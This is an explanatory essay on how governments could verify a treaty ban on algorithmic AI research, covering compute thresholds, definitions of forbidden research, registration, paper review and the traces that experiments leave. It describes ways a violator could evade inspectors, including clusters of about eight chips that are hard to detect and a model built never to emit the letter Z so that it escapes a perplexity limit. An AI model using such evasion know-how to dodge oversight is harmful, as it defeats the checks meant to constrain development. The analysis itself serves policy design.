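# Verifying a ban on algorithmic AI research

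## Why a halt might ban research, and who would check

Algorithmic AI research is the search for better ways to build AI models, including better designs, training procedures and uses of data. Some proposals to halt AI development would ban much of this research, as well as limit the chips that developers may use. Their supporters want to prevent or delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think people could lose control of it and humanity might not survive. Governments that signed such a ban would want to know whether the other signatories were keeping it. This would be harder to check than a limit on weapons, because inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but a new training method is an idea that may fit in a few lines of code.

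### Training, experiments and FLOP

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. Chips run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers usually train a model first on a large, broad set of data (pre-training) and then on narrower material that shapes it for use (post-training). Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and does not change the parameters.

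Researchers also run experiments to find out whether a new method helps. They might train one small model with the method and one without, then compare them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites reports from industry that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, so a laboratory that plans to rely on an idea has to test it again with more chips.

AI computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Nvidia's H100, a chip often used for comparison, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a single H100 about 320 years. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips. MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty estimates that by 2025 they had trained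 about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff wrote the draft.

Some methods need fewer operations than others to reach the same result. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, but multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the product gives the same answer, 5,050, in two steps. Algorithmic efficiency in AI is similarly a measure of how much capability a training method yields from a given amount of computation. One well-known gain came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that the transformer cut the number of operations needed for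 a given result by a factor of 7.2.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A treaty that forbids training runs above a fixed number of FLOP would hold capability down only if methods stopped improving, and they have been improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models' test results with their training compute. Its central estimate is that each year, a given capability takes about a sixth of the computation it took the year before. At that rate, a result that needed 10^25 FLOP would need about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^23 after two.

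Fewer operations also mean fewer chips, or less time on the same chips. The table applies that one result to a cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It assumes the chips run without pause at their rated speed. Real training falls well short of that, so it would take longer.

| Years of sixfold progress | FLOP for the same result | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 20 years |
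| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 6.7 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 34 days |

Three years later, a run that once needed a large data centre would take a month or two on the kind of cluster a well-funded university laboratory owns.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The treaty proposal uses threefold. At that rate, the last row of the table is reached after about five years instead of three, which matters a good deal to a diplomat but does not change the direction of the trend.

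*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training: the move to transformers from an older network design, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If that is right, part of the apparently steady yearly gain comes from growing budgets, and a cap on compute would slow it without a ban on research, which weakens the case for a ban. However, the evidence rests partly on extrapolation. The argument also concerns how fast the cap weakens, and it doesn't rule out a new method that works well at small scale.

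The treaty's administrators could lower the limit every year, but they would also have to look for ever smaller clusters. If 16 H100s is the smallest cluster worth finding today, then after one year of sixfold progress inspectors would need to find any cluster of three, and after two years any machine with half the power of an H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would need to start looking for home computers soon after that. If progress were threefold a year, they would reach that point in about three and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

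They also give two reasons that do not depend on a steady trend. The first is that progress sometimes jumps. The transformer was worth around two years of average progress, and another jump like it could come with little warning, whereas if the limits weakened gradually, everyone could at least see it happening. The second is that someone might find a way to build powerful AI outside deep learning, the present approach of training large networks on large amounts of data. If the new approach needed far fewer chips, controls on chips would do little to restrict it. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say that they are not excited about the prospect, but they don't see how a halt could last without such restrictions.

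### The draft treaty

Their draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed text of such a halt. It has two pillars, chip controls and research restrictions.

Under the draft's chip controls, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone training one with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report the run beforehand, open the code and data to review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The draft counts other chips in H100-equivalents so that mixed groups can be measured on one scale.

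The cluster limit and the training limits support each other. Sixteen H100s can get through 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but at their rated speed they would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone cheating with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would therefore take a very long time to break the upper limit.

Scher and colleagues set that upper limit slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They wanted a margin below those models, but on the sixfold estimate it is already gone. A run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve about as much as a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP did when the draft appeared, which is twice DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The draft lets its administrators revise the thresholds, and Scher and colleagues expected that this might be necessary.

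The research restrictions would mainly cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Enforcement would start within each country. Under Article IX, each country would assign a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the banned areas, explain what is banned, punish violators, and contain accidental discoveries.

A rival government would take little comfort from that, so the article adds an international layer. It lists three checks that the treaty's technical staff could develop:

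- interviews with people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it;
- monitoring of those people's employment and, in one version of the text, their whereabouts;
- auditors stationed inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

Although the draft treaty sets up international bodies, it relies mainly on the United States and China to check each other. The two countries would conduct the interviews and supply the auditors, and a researcher's home country could sit in to prevent misconduct. They would also form the treaty's first Executive Council, each with a veto. The technical staff would have to pass everything they learned, unfiltered, to both governments, and each government would also run its own verification effort with its own intelligence services.

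The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a partial precedent for monitoring employment. It kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in paid, peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. But Article IX gives inspectors little guidance. It sets no number of interviews and no standard of evidence, and it states only that the checks "could include" the three it lists. Scher's June 2026 paper catalogues 28 possible mechanisms in an attempt to fill this gap.

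No government backs the draft, and its authors say the political will for it does not yet exist. A milder proposal, which its advocates call pacing, did win support in 2026. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) quotes the letter as saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

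One of the signatories was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He later proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Their role would be similar to that of the auditors in Article IX. But Amodei does not want a halt, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The US government has backed even less. The accord that the White House reached with six AI companies in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

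One option in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closer to a halt than the other pacing proposals. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training new models. A rule about chips alone would not stop algorithmic research, because, as AI Futures Project concedes, people at those companies would go on making inference more efficient.

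### What verification means, and who might cheat

Scher uses "verification" for any method that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping to the agreed rules. This is broader than the usual sense because it includes measures that prevent violations as well as those that detect them. Verification is also a matter of degree. An interview that turns up nothing should raise an inspecting government's confidence a little, and the amount depends on how likely the interview was to expose a liar. The verification authority is the body that does the checking, and inspectors are its employees.

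How much any check is worth also depends on who is breaking the rules. Scher has three kinds of violator in mind.

A state that signed the treaty might run a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Its managers would be very good at security and might have data centres unknown to inspectors. Interviews and audits do little until someone has found people to interview or buildings to audit, and the state would be hiding both.

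At a known company, by contrast, inspectors would have difficulty telling forbidden research from legitimate work. Scher names OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect as examples of organisations that are highly competent at AI development and generally law-abiding. Inspectors would know the address and could demand access to the staff, the code and the chips. But the company would still have legitimate work, such as running its existing models for customers, and some of that work would look a lot like the research that the treaty forbids.

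Then there are rogue academics and other small groups, perhaps with ideological motives and little money. If they make progress at all, Scher expects it to come slowly, with contributions from many people, or else through a new approach to AI. They are probably the least likely of the three to build something dangerous in a given year, but they are also the hardest to rule out. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and AI chips, but they grant that work on an alternative to deep learning might take only a few people and ordinary hardware.

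## Writing a rule that inspectors can apply

Inspectors have to know what a violation looks like before they can look for one. Suppose two researchers have trained the same small model twice, once with a new method and once without. If the agreement forbids all new training, this is a violation regardless of what the method does. If it forbids research that makes AI more efficient, the inspectors have to find out what the method does and whether it would help anyone build a better model, which the researchers themselves may not know yet.

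Scher leaves open which research an agreement should forbid, but makes a similar point about software that monitors what AI chips are doing. If all new training were banned, the software would only have to distinguish training from inference. Scher expects most realistic bans to be harder to enforce.

### Article VIII of the draft treaty

Article VIII of the draft treaty lists five categories of research. The broadest covers improvements to the methods used to create frontier models (roughly, the most capable ones) that would make models more capable, or would make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI. Inspectors would have to recognise both that a method is new and that it would help. They could check novelty against a record of the methods known when the ban began, if somebody had compiled one. The word "would" is harder to apply, because inspectors would have to predict a method's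 effect. If a researcher tries a method and it slows training, nothing has improved, so on a literal reading the researcher has not broken the rule. But a ban that covered only successful experiments would still let researchers search for improvements.

Another category covers training methods that spread the work over scattered machines, or that suit consumer hardware. Such methods would let people train models where chip monitors could not find them. Inspectors could often recognise this work from the code, which has to run over slow connections or in small memories. They would still need a cut-off, because developers already spread ordinary training over thousands of chips in one building. A lecturer who fits a small model onto a gaming computer for a class might also break the rule.

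The draft also restricts research into forms of AI beyond machine learning, the family of methods in which a program learns from data. Inspectors would not know what to look for in this research, because nobody knows what a successor to machine learning would look like. The category could include theorem provers, route planners and simulations of insect brains, or almost nothing, depending on how inspectors interpret "artificial intelligence". Even AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, does not divide neatly into today's categories of pre-training, post-training and inference.

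The remaining categories cover better ways of making AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones. Rules for these are easier to apply, because inspectors can measure a chip. Scher notes that a handful of companies make all the cutting-edge chips and that either the design or the finished chip would reveal its performance. Deciding which chips count as AI chips is harder, since the same factories also make chips for phones and games consoles.

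Article VIII then divides all this research into controlled work, which governments must monitor and open to review, and banned work, which they must prevent. (In the draft, "restricted research" covers both kinds, while Scher uses the term only for the banned kind.) A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical staff, not the article itself, would decide which research belongs in each category. The division would also answer researchers' questions and move the boundary as conditions changed.

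Negotiators cannot list methods that do not exist yet, so a body like this seems unavoidable. But this means inspectors could not tell from the treaty alone whether they had found a violation. They would need the division's rulings, including the one in force on the day the researcher did the work. The boundary would also matter outside laboratories, because the draft forbids governments to assist banned research by funding, teaching or publishing it.

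### Ways to draw the line

Most of Article VIII defines banned research by its expected effect. This matches the concerns of the treaty's supporters, but it misses any work whose benefit nobody foresees and covers a great deal of ordinary computing. Faster compilers and better network cables make AI cheaper to develop, and an engineer who streamlines a hospital's image-recognition software also does so slightly.

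A rule about purpose would spare that engineer and anyone who found an efficient method while looking for something else. But inspectors would have to establish what people intended, mostly from documents that a careful violator would write expecting inspectors to read them.

A rule that bans an activity, such as running new training experiments, removes most of this guesswork, because inspectors can check what the chips are doing without having to establish why. A ban on training experiments would not cover theory, improvements to inference, or better ways of organising finished models into teams. It would also stop most experimental research on AI safety, and would prevent a biologist from training a model to recognise birdsong. This would be far stricter than the draft treaty's chip controls, which allow small training runs without permission.

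A list of permitted methods shifts the burden to the researcher, who must show that a method is on the list or ask for it to be added. Inspectors then compare code with the list, which software might be able to do. It is hard to decide when a changed method counts as a new one. Researchers constantly adjust settings and recombine old parts, and most of those changes are harmless, but some recombinations have been important advances.

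A frozen list might not stop efficiency from rising either, because many methods help more as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail without limits on compute. The draft's ceiling on training runs would guard against that.

Inspectors could also ignore the method and count the computation an experiment uses. The draft already does this for training runs, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for cautious thresholds because nobody knows how much computation dangerous capabilities require. Two hostile governments could at least agree on a count, but as a test for research it misses too much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36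 pre-training innovations used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that about half needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. The same rule would also cover a large weather model that has nothing to do with general-purpose AI. If someone wrote an exemption for it, inspectors would again have to judge the purpose of the research.

### Limits on measured results

The last option, which attracted a lot of interest in late 2026, is to test the finished model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training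 stage, and can also be expressed as perplexity. In principle, inspectors could run the model on a test text and read off a number without having to understand the company's methods.

In practice the number depends on how the model divides up text. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually report the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. If one splits the document into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 1.0 and about 0.81, so the second seems better although it isn't. For this reason, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look better than they are relative to OpenAI's.

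The choice of test text also matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code kept out of training, a test that a rival government could hardly rerun. Both problems seem fixable. Inspectors could divide by characters instead of tokens, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily assemble a shared test set.

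Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing that letter is infinite, and a limit on how low perplexity can go would never apply to it. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would be unclear even to an honest company. If it switched from training models to predict the next token to training them to fill in gaps, its loss figures might no longer be comparable, and it might have had good technical reasons for the change.

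Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Much of that is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

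A more basic objection to using this approach for a research ban is that a limit on finished models does not restrict research. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would still have a reason to find better methods and save them up. Someone could leak or steal the methods, or a company could use them all at once when the limit was relaxed. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much better if it also limited progress in pre-training algorithms, and they have published a separate note on how to do this. But adding such a limit loses the main advantage of measuring results. Inspectors can't measure an unused discovery in a large model, so they would have to look at experiments, code and notes, and would again need a definition of forbidden research.

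### A definition written for pacing

The most careful recent attempt at a definition comes from the debate on pacing, where the aim may be only to slow AI development. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose what share of their compute goes into improving capabilities and keep that share under a cap. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year.

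Larsen and Dean count any compute that advances capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of these. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use the uncounted compute internally to advance capabilities very much.

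Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take up the wording in more detail. They want a definition with three properties:

- cutting the compute spent on "capabilities activities" should slow AI progress substantially;
- this should stay true when companies relabel or rearrange their work to escape the definition;
- reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

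The last of these is the most useful for inspectors, because an inspection system can rely on experts agreeing that a technique belongs in a particular category. Two experts might agree on that quickly even if they disagree for years about whether the technique will matter.

Westover and Sheffield observe that a very simple definition, one that counts everything an AI company does, has all three properties. They prefer something narrower because they want companies to have compute left for safety work, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. So they leave room for exemptions, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest removing one or both of those exemptions if the definition proves too hard to apply.

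They think the boundary of what helps capabilities is too fuzzy for their definition to capture accurately, so they choose which errors to accept. They would much rather count a harmless activity as capabilities work than let a harmful one through. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so it does not matter much how the definition classifies them.

For pacing, both choices make sense. If a company with 100,000 H100s and a 15% cap mislabels an experiment on eight of them, its reported share is wrong by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Larger experiments use most of the compute, and pacing is meant to slow those. But eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. A total ban that ignored work on that scale would miss about half the problem, or somewhat less if many of the ideas later turned out to need large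 tests.

The preference for false positives also does more harm under a ban. If an auditor wrongly counts a project towards a cap, the company has to find some compute elsewhere, whereas a researcher could face prosecution if an inspector wrongly classifies a project as banned. To avoid this, the Research Controls division could use the draft treaty's controlled category. It could define controlled work broadly and accept plenty of false positives there, because controlled work is only monitored, while keeping the banned category narrow.

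### Four hard cases

The table applies five of these rules to four projects that could plausibly come before the division. It omits the rule about purpose because the answer under that rule would depend on who did the work and why.

| Project | Expected effect | No new training experiments | Permitted methods | Compute used | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety experiment that also speeds up training | Forbidden, if anyone foresees the gain | Forbidden | Forbidden if the method is new | Depends on size | Allowed unless the model passes the limit |
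| Faster inference kernel | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden until approved | Allowed | Allowed |
| Theorem about optimisation | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed until someone uses it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Data-cleaning tool | Forbidden if it helps general-purpose models | Allowed until someone trains a model to test it | Forbidden until approved | Usually allowed | Allowed unless a model trained with it passes the limit |

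A safety team might study what the parts of a network do and find that many of them do nothing, and that leaving those parts out makes training a fifth cheaper. Larsen and Dean's definition would count this project as capabilities work, but nobody could have classified it correctly on the day it began. The team also can't forget what it learned, so under a ban the division would have to decide whether the team may continue and who else may hear about the finding.

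An inference kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular chip. Making one faster looks like routine engineering, because the model stays the same and can answer more questions on the same chips. A faster kernel could also speed up reinforcement learning, which involves running a model over and over to generate attempts at a task. Article VIII mentions efficiency in "use", so it would probably cover faster kernels. Controlled status seems a better fit than a ban, because a company that serves existing models has a legitimate reason to want them.

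The theorem is harder to deal with. A mathematician proves that a certain way of adjusting parameters reaches a good answer in fewer steps. The proof needs no chips, and airlines or power companies may want the result more than AI developers do. The division could allow the theorem but forbid its use in training large models. Inspectors would then at least have code to look for, although anyone with a secret project could still read the proof.

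AI companies prepare training text with tools that delete duplicate or garbled records, and libraries and hospitals use such tools too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data in what people call algorithmic progress, because it also reduces the compute needed for a given capability. Scher thinks an agreement may struggle to define improvements to data and suggests restricting things that inspectors could check more directly, such as how much of the data is AI-generated, which models generated it, and which subjects it covers. Rules like these would not restrict the cleaning tools or any real gains from using them.

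### Registering plans and reviewing papers

Scher suggests settling many such questions before the work begins. High-risk organisations and researchers would register their plans for controlled research, and the verification authority would screen the plans, perhaps with software to keep delays short. The kernel engineer would get an answer before writing the kernel. The safety team would probably get permission, and the authority could require it to stop and report if it found an unexpected gain in efficiency.

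Registration mainly prevents accidental violations, but it also helps inspectors. Once researchers must register every project in a category, an unregistered project breaks the rules whatever its effect would have been. Inspectors can use code and records to check whether researchers did what they said they would do, instead of having to prove that a method would improve AI. According to Scher, a violation would then mean either that the authority misclassified a plan or that someone evaded registration, a flagrant violation.

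The effects of research are hard to predict, so the authority will misclassify some plans. One difficulty is that a method's benefit can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters on each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A reviewer who saw only the small run might reasonably call the gain trivial. Some methods even make small models worse and help only large ones, so requiring a small test first would not solve the problem. The draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would keep honest developers from reaching the larger scale in Davidson's example, but a secret project with enough chips could still use a method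 at that scale after reviewers had passed it as harmless.

Reviewing papers before publication gives the authority more information, because by then the researchers have results. Scher cites two American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of sensitive patent applications. Both raise questions about free speech that the courts have not fully settled. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

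Reviewing a paper can only stop its method from spreading further, because the authors already know the method when they submit it. Review may fail even at that, because computer scientists often post their code in public while they work. Scher says this practice would have to change for high-risk research. Review would also miss secret projects, since nobody running one would submit a paper.

### Section T of the Iran deal

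The 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme is a precedent for an arms-control rule about computer research. In Section T of the deal's first annex, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. The section also covered certain detonation systems, high-speed cameras and other instruments for studying explosions, and neutron sources driven by explosives.

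This was a much tighter definition than Article VIII's. Inspectors would only have had to recognise that a simulation modelled a nuclear bomb, not predict whether it would help Iran build one. Recognising this could still be difficult, since similar software can model a conventional explosion if the user enters different materials and shapes. The deal had something like registration for the detonation systems and instruments, because a commission of its members could approve non-nuclear uses, subject to monitoring, but it made no such exception for the computer models.

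The dispute was about how to verify Section T. Other parts of the deal required Iran to declare particular activities or give inspectors access to them, but Section T did not require this for computer models. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Reuters that the agency's tools for this section were limited, and asked the deal's members to clarify it. Russia held that the agency had no mandate to verify Section T, while the United States insisted that it did. Some of the deal's defenders argued that the agency could use its general rights to request access to suspicious sites, but those rights help only if inspectors already suspect a site. The agency's later reports listed Section T among the commitments it was verifying, without explaining how it would find a forbidden model on an Iranian computer.

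Article VIII avoids this gap for controlled research, because governments would have to make that work available for review. For banned research, the article only requires each government to prevent the work. Inspectors' rights to look for banned research would depend on Article IX, which lists checks that the treaty's staff "could" develop. A government with something to hide could argue over the word "could", much as Russia argued over Section T.

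## What traces forbidden research leaves

A forbidden computer model of a bomb could sit on one machine in Iran without anyone outside noticing. A forbidden idea about AI is just as easy to hide at first, but researchers usually have to share it with more people and test it on more chips before it can improve a powerful model.

Suppose an engineer suspects that a language model does more computation than necessary on easy words such as "the". Training might be cheaper if the model processed those words with only half of its layers, the successive steps of its calculation. The engineer makes some notes, then tests the change on a small model. If the change helps, a team repeats the test with more chips, uses it in a full training run, and releases the finished model.

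| Stage | Traces | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Notes, messages, questions to an AI assistant | Colleagues, the employer, companies that run the messaging and AI services |
| Small experiment | Code, logs, a few chips for a few days, a small rental bill | Colleagues, whoever administers the machines, a cloud company |
| Larger test | Dozens or hundreds of chips, a budget, several engineers, changes to shared code | Managers, accountants, the data centre's operator, chip monitors |
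| Full training run | Thousands of chips for weeks or months, megawatts of power, a large team | All of these, plus the power company, chip suppliers and foreign intelligence services |
| Released model | Its answers, speed and price, and sometimes its parameters | Customers, rivals, inspectors and the public |

Many ideas fail before the larger test, so a good deal of forbidden research would leave only the traces in the first two rows. These traces are mostly records, which a careful violator can delete or keep on a computer with no network connection. But working without records is hard, because someone who has tried forty versions of a method is unlikely to remember how each one did. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, and often create a paper trail.

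The physical traces grow with the number of chips. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, no more than a few kitchen ovens do. Ten thousand H100s draw more than 10 megawatts and need a building with its own cooling and a large power connection. How much forbidden research inspectors could miss therefore depends on how much a researcher can do with a single server.

### How little computation a discovery takes

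The most direct evidence on this comes from Barnett's catalogue of 36 pre-training innovations. It starts from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. Barnett included only methods used in these models or their direct predecessors, which leaves out ideas that attracted citations but never reached a leading model. For each method, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total computation behind all the models the researchers trained for it. Where the paper gave enough detail, Barnett also estimated the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

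Eighteen of the 36 innovations took about 10^21 FLOP or less. Barnett could estimate chip capacity for only 23 of them, and about half of those used no more than eight H100-equivalents.

Eight H100s have a combined rated speed of 8 × 10^15 operations a second. In real training they might reach 40% of that, or 3.2 × 10^15. At this speed, a run of 10^21 FLOP takes about 312,000 seconds, or 3.6 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a thousand times as long, about ten years. The table gives the same calculation for some of the innovations in the catalogue.

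| Research | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.3 days |
| Chinchilla, on how to balance model size and data (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 | just over a year |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to guess several tokens ahead (2024) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.8 years |

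Repeating the experiments behind the transformer would take an afternoon on eight H100s. The original experiments used eight Nvidia P100s, older chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

This makes research at the second stage hard to catch. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, and renting them for 3.6 days at that year's typical prices cost about $2,000, which would hardly stand out in a university's accounts. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so owning eight would not be suspicious. Scher calls clusters of about eight "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

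Research with a low FLOP count can still require many chips. Nine of the innovations Barnett examined took negligible computation, mostly because they produce mathematically identical results faster. Researchers can test such a method without training a whole model, but they may need a lot of hardware for a short time, especially if the method divides work among chips. Of the 18 innovations at or below 10^21 FLOP, six used between 16 and 480 H100-equivalents.

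A monitor that looks only for large training runs could miss tests like these. An hour on 480 H100s uses at most 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, well under the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty requires developers to report a run. The data centre's operator would still know who had used the chips and when, so inspectors would do better to ask for the booking records than for a list of large runs.

Barnett's figures may be too low because they come from published papers, which seldom describe failures. If a team makes ten attempts of similar size for every one that works, the compute rises from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP, and the time on eight chips rises from 3.6 days to 36, which is still practical. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and unpublished work from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it often misses later work that confirmed a method at larger scale.

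The requirements have also been rising. The FLOP used by innovations that needed more than negligible computation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the chip capacity they used grew about twofold. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10^21 FLOP, and seven took more than 6 × 10^22, which would require at least seven months on eight H100s. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to notice.

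But researchers use more chips partly because they have more. Barnett warns that the estimates may exceed what the discoveries required, and that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. An inspector should probably treat the 2028 projection as a guess about how laboratories would behave without a ban.

### Why ideas need larger tests

A hidden project that stayed on eight chips would have trouble telling which of its discoveries would matter for large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts two methods. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and still helps large ones. Multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs, made little difference to small models and became important only as models grew. A researcher who tested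 both only on a small model might have discarded multi-query attention.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes cut the computation by less than half. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, they come to a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the network design that the transformer replaced, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

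Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated this widening gap to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023, and estimated that the early transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale. A better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

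These multiply to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At the smallest scales, the total is less than 100, even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes. A small error in the LSTM's curve would change the 3,360 figure a lot.

If the pattern holds, a group with a small cluster gets less benefit from the methods it finds and may reject the best ones. A larger test would address both problems but leave larger traces. At 40% of its rated speed, one H100 performs about 10^21 FLOP a month. A test of 10^23 FLOP would therefore take a month on about 100 H100s, six times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. The group could instead run eight H100s for a year, or try to disguise the test as permitted work on a monitored cluster.

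However, the two scale-dependent changes took very different amounts of compute to discover. The better balance between model size and training data came from the Chinchilla experiments, which took 10^23 FLOP, and the old and new balances perform about equally well in small models. The transformer became far more valuable with large compute budgets, but it was already ahead at small scale, and its inventors saw the advantage with 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Inspectors therefore can't assume that the next idea of that importance would need a big cluster.

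Past discoveries may also be a poor guide to what people would find under a ban. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because their budgets were growing. If a treaty froze those budgets, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on a few chips, the methods inspectors are least likely to notice.

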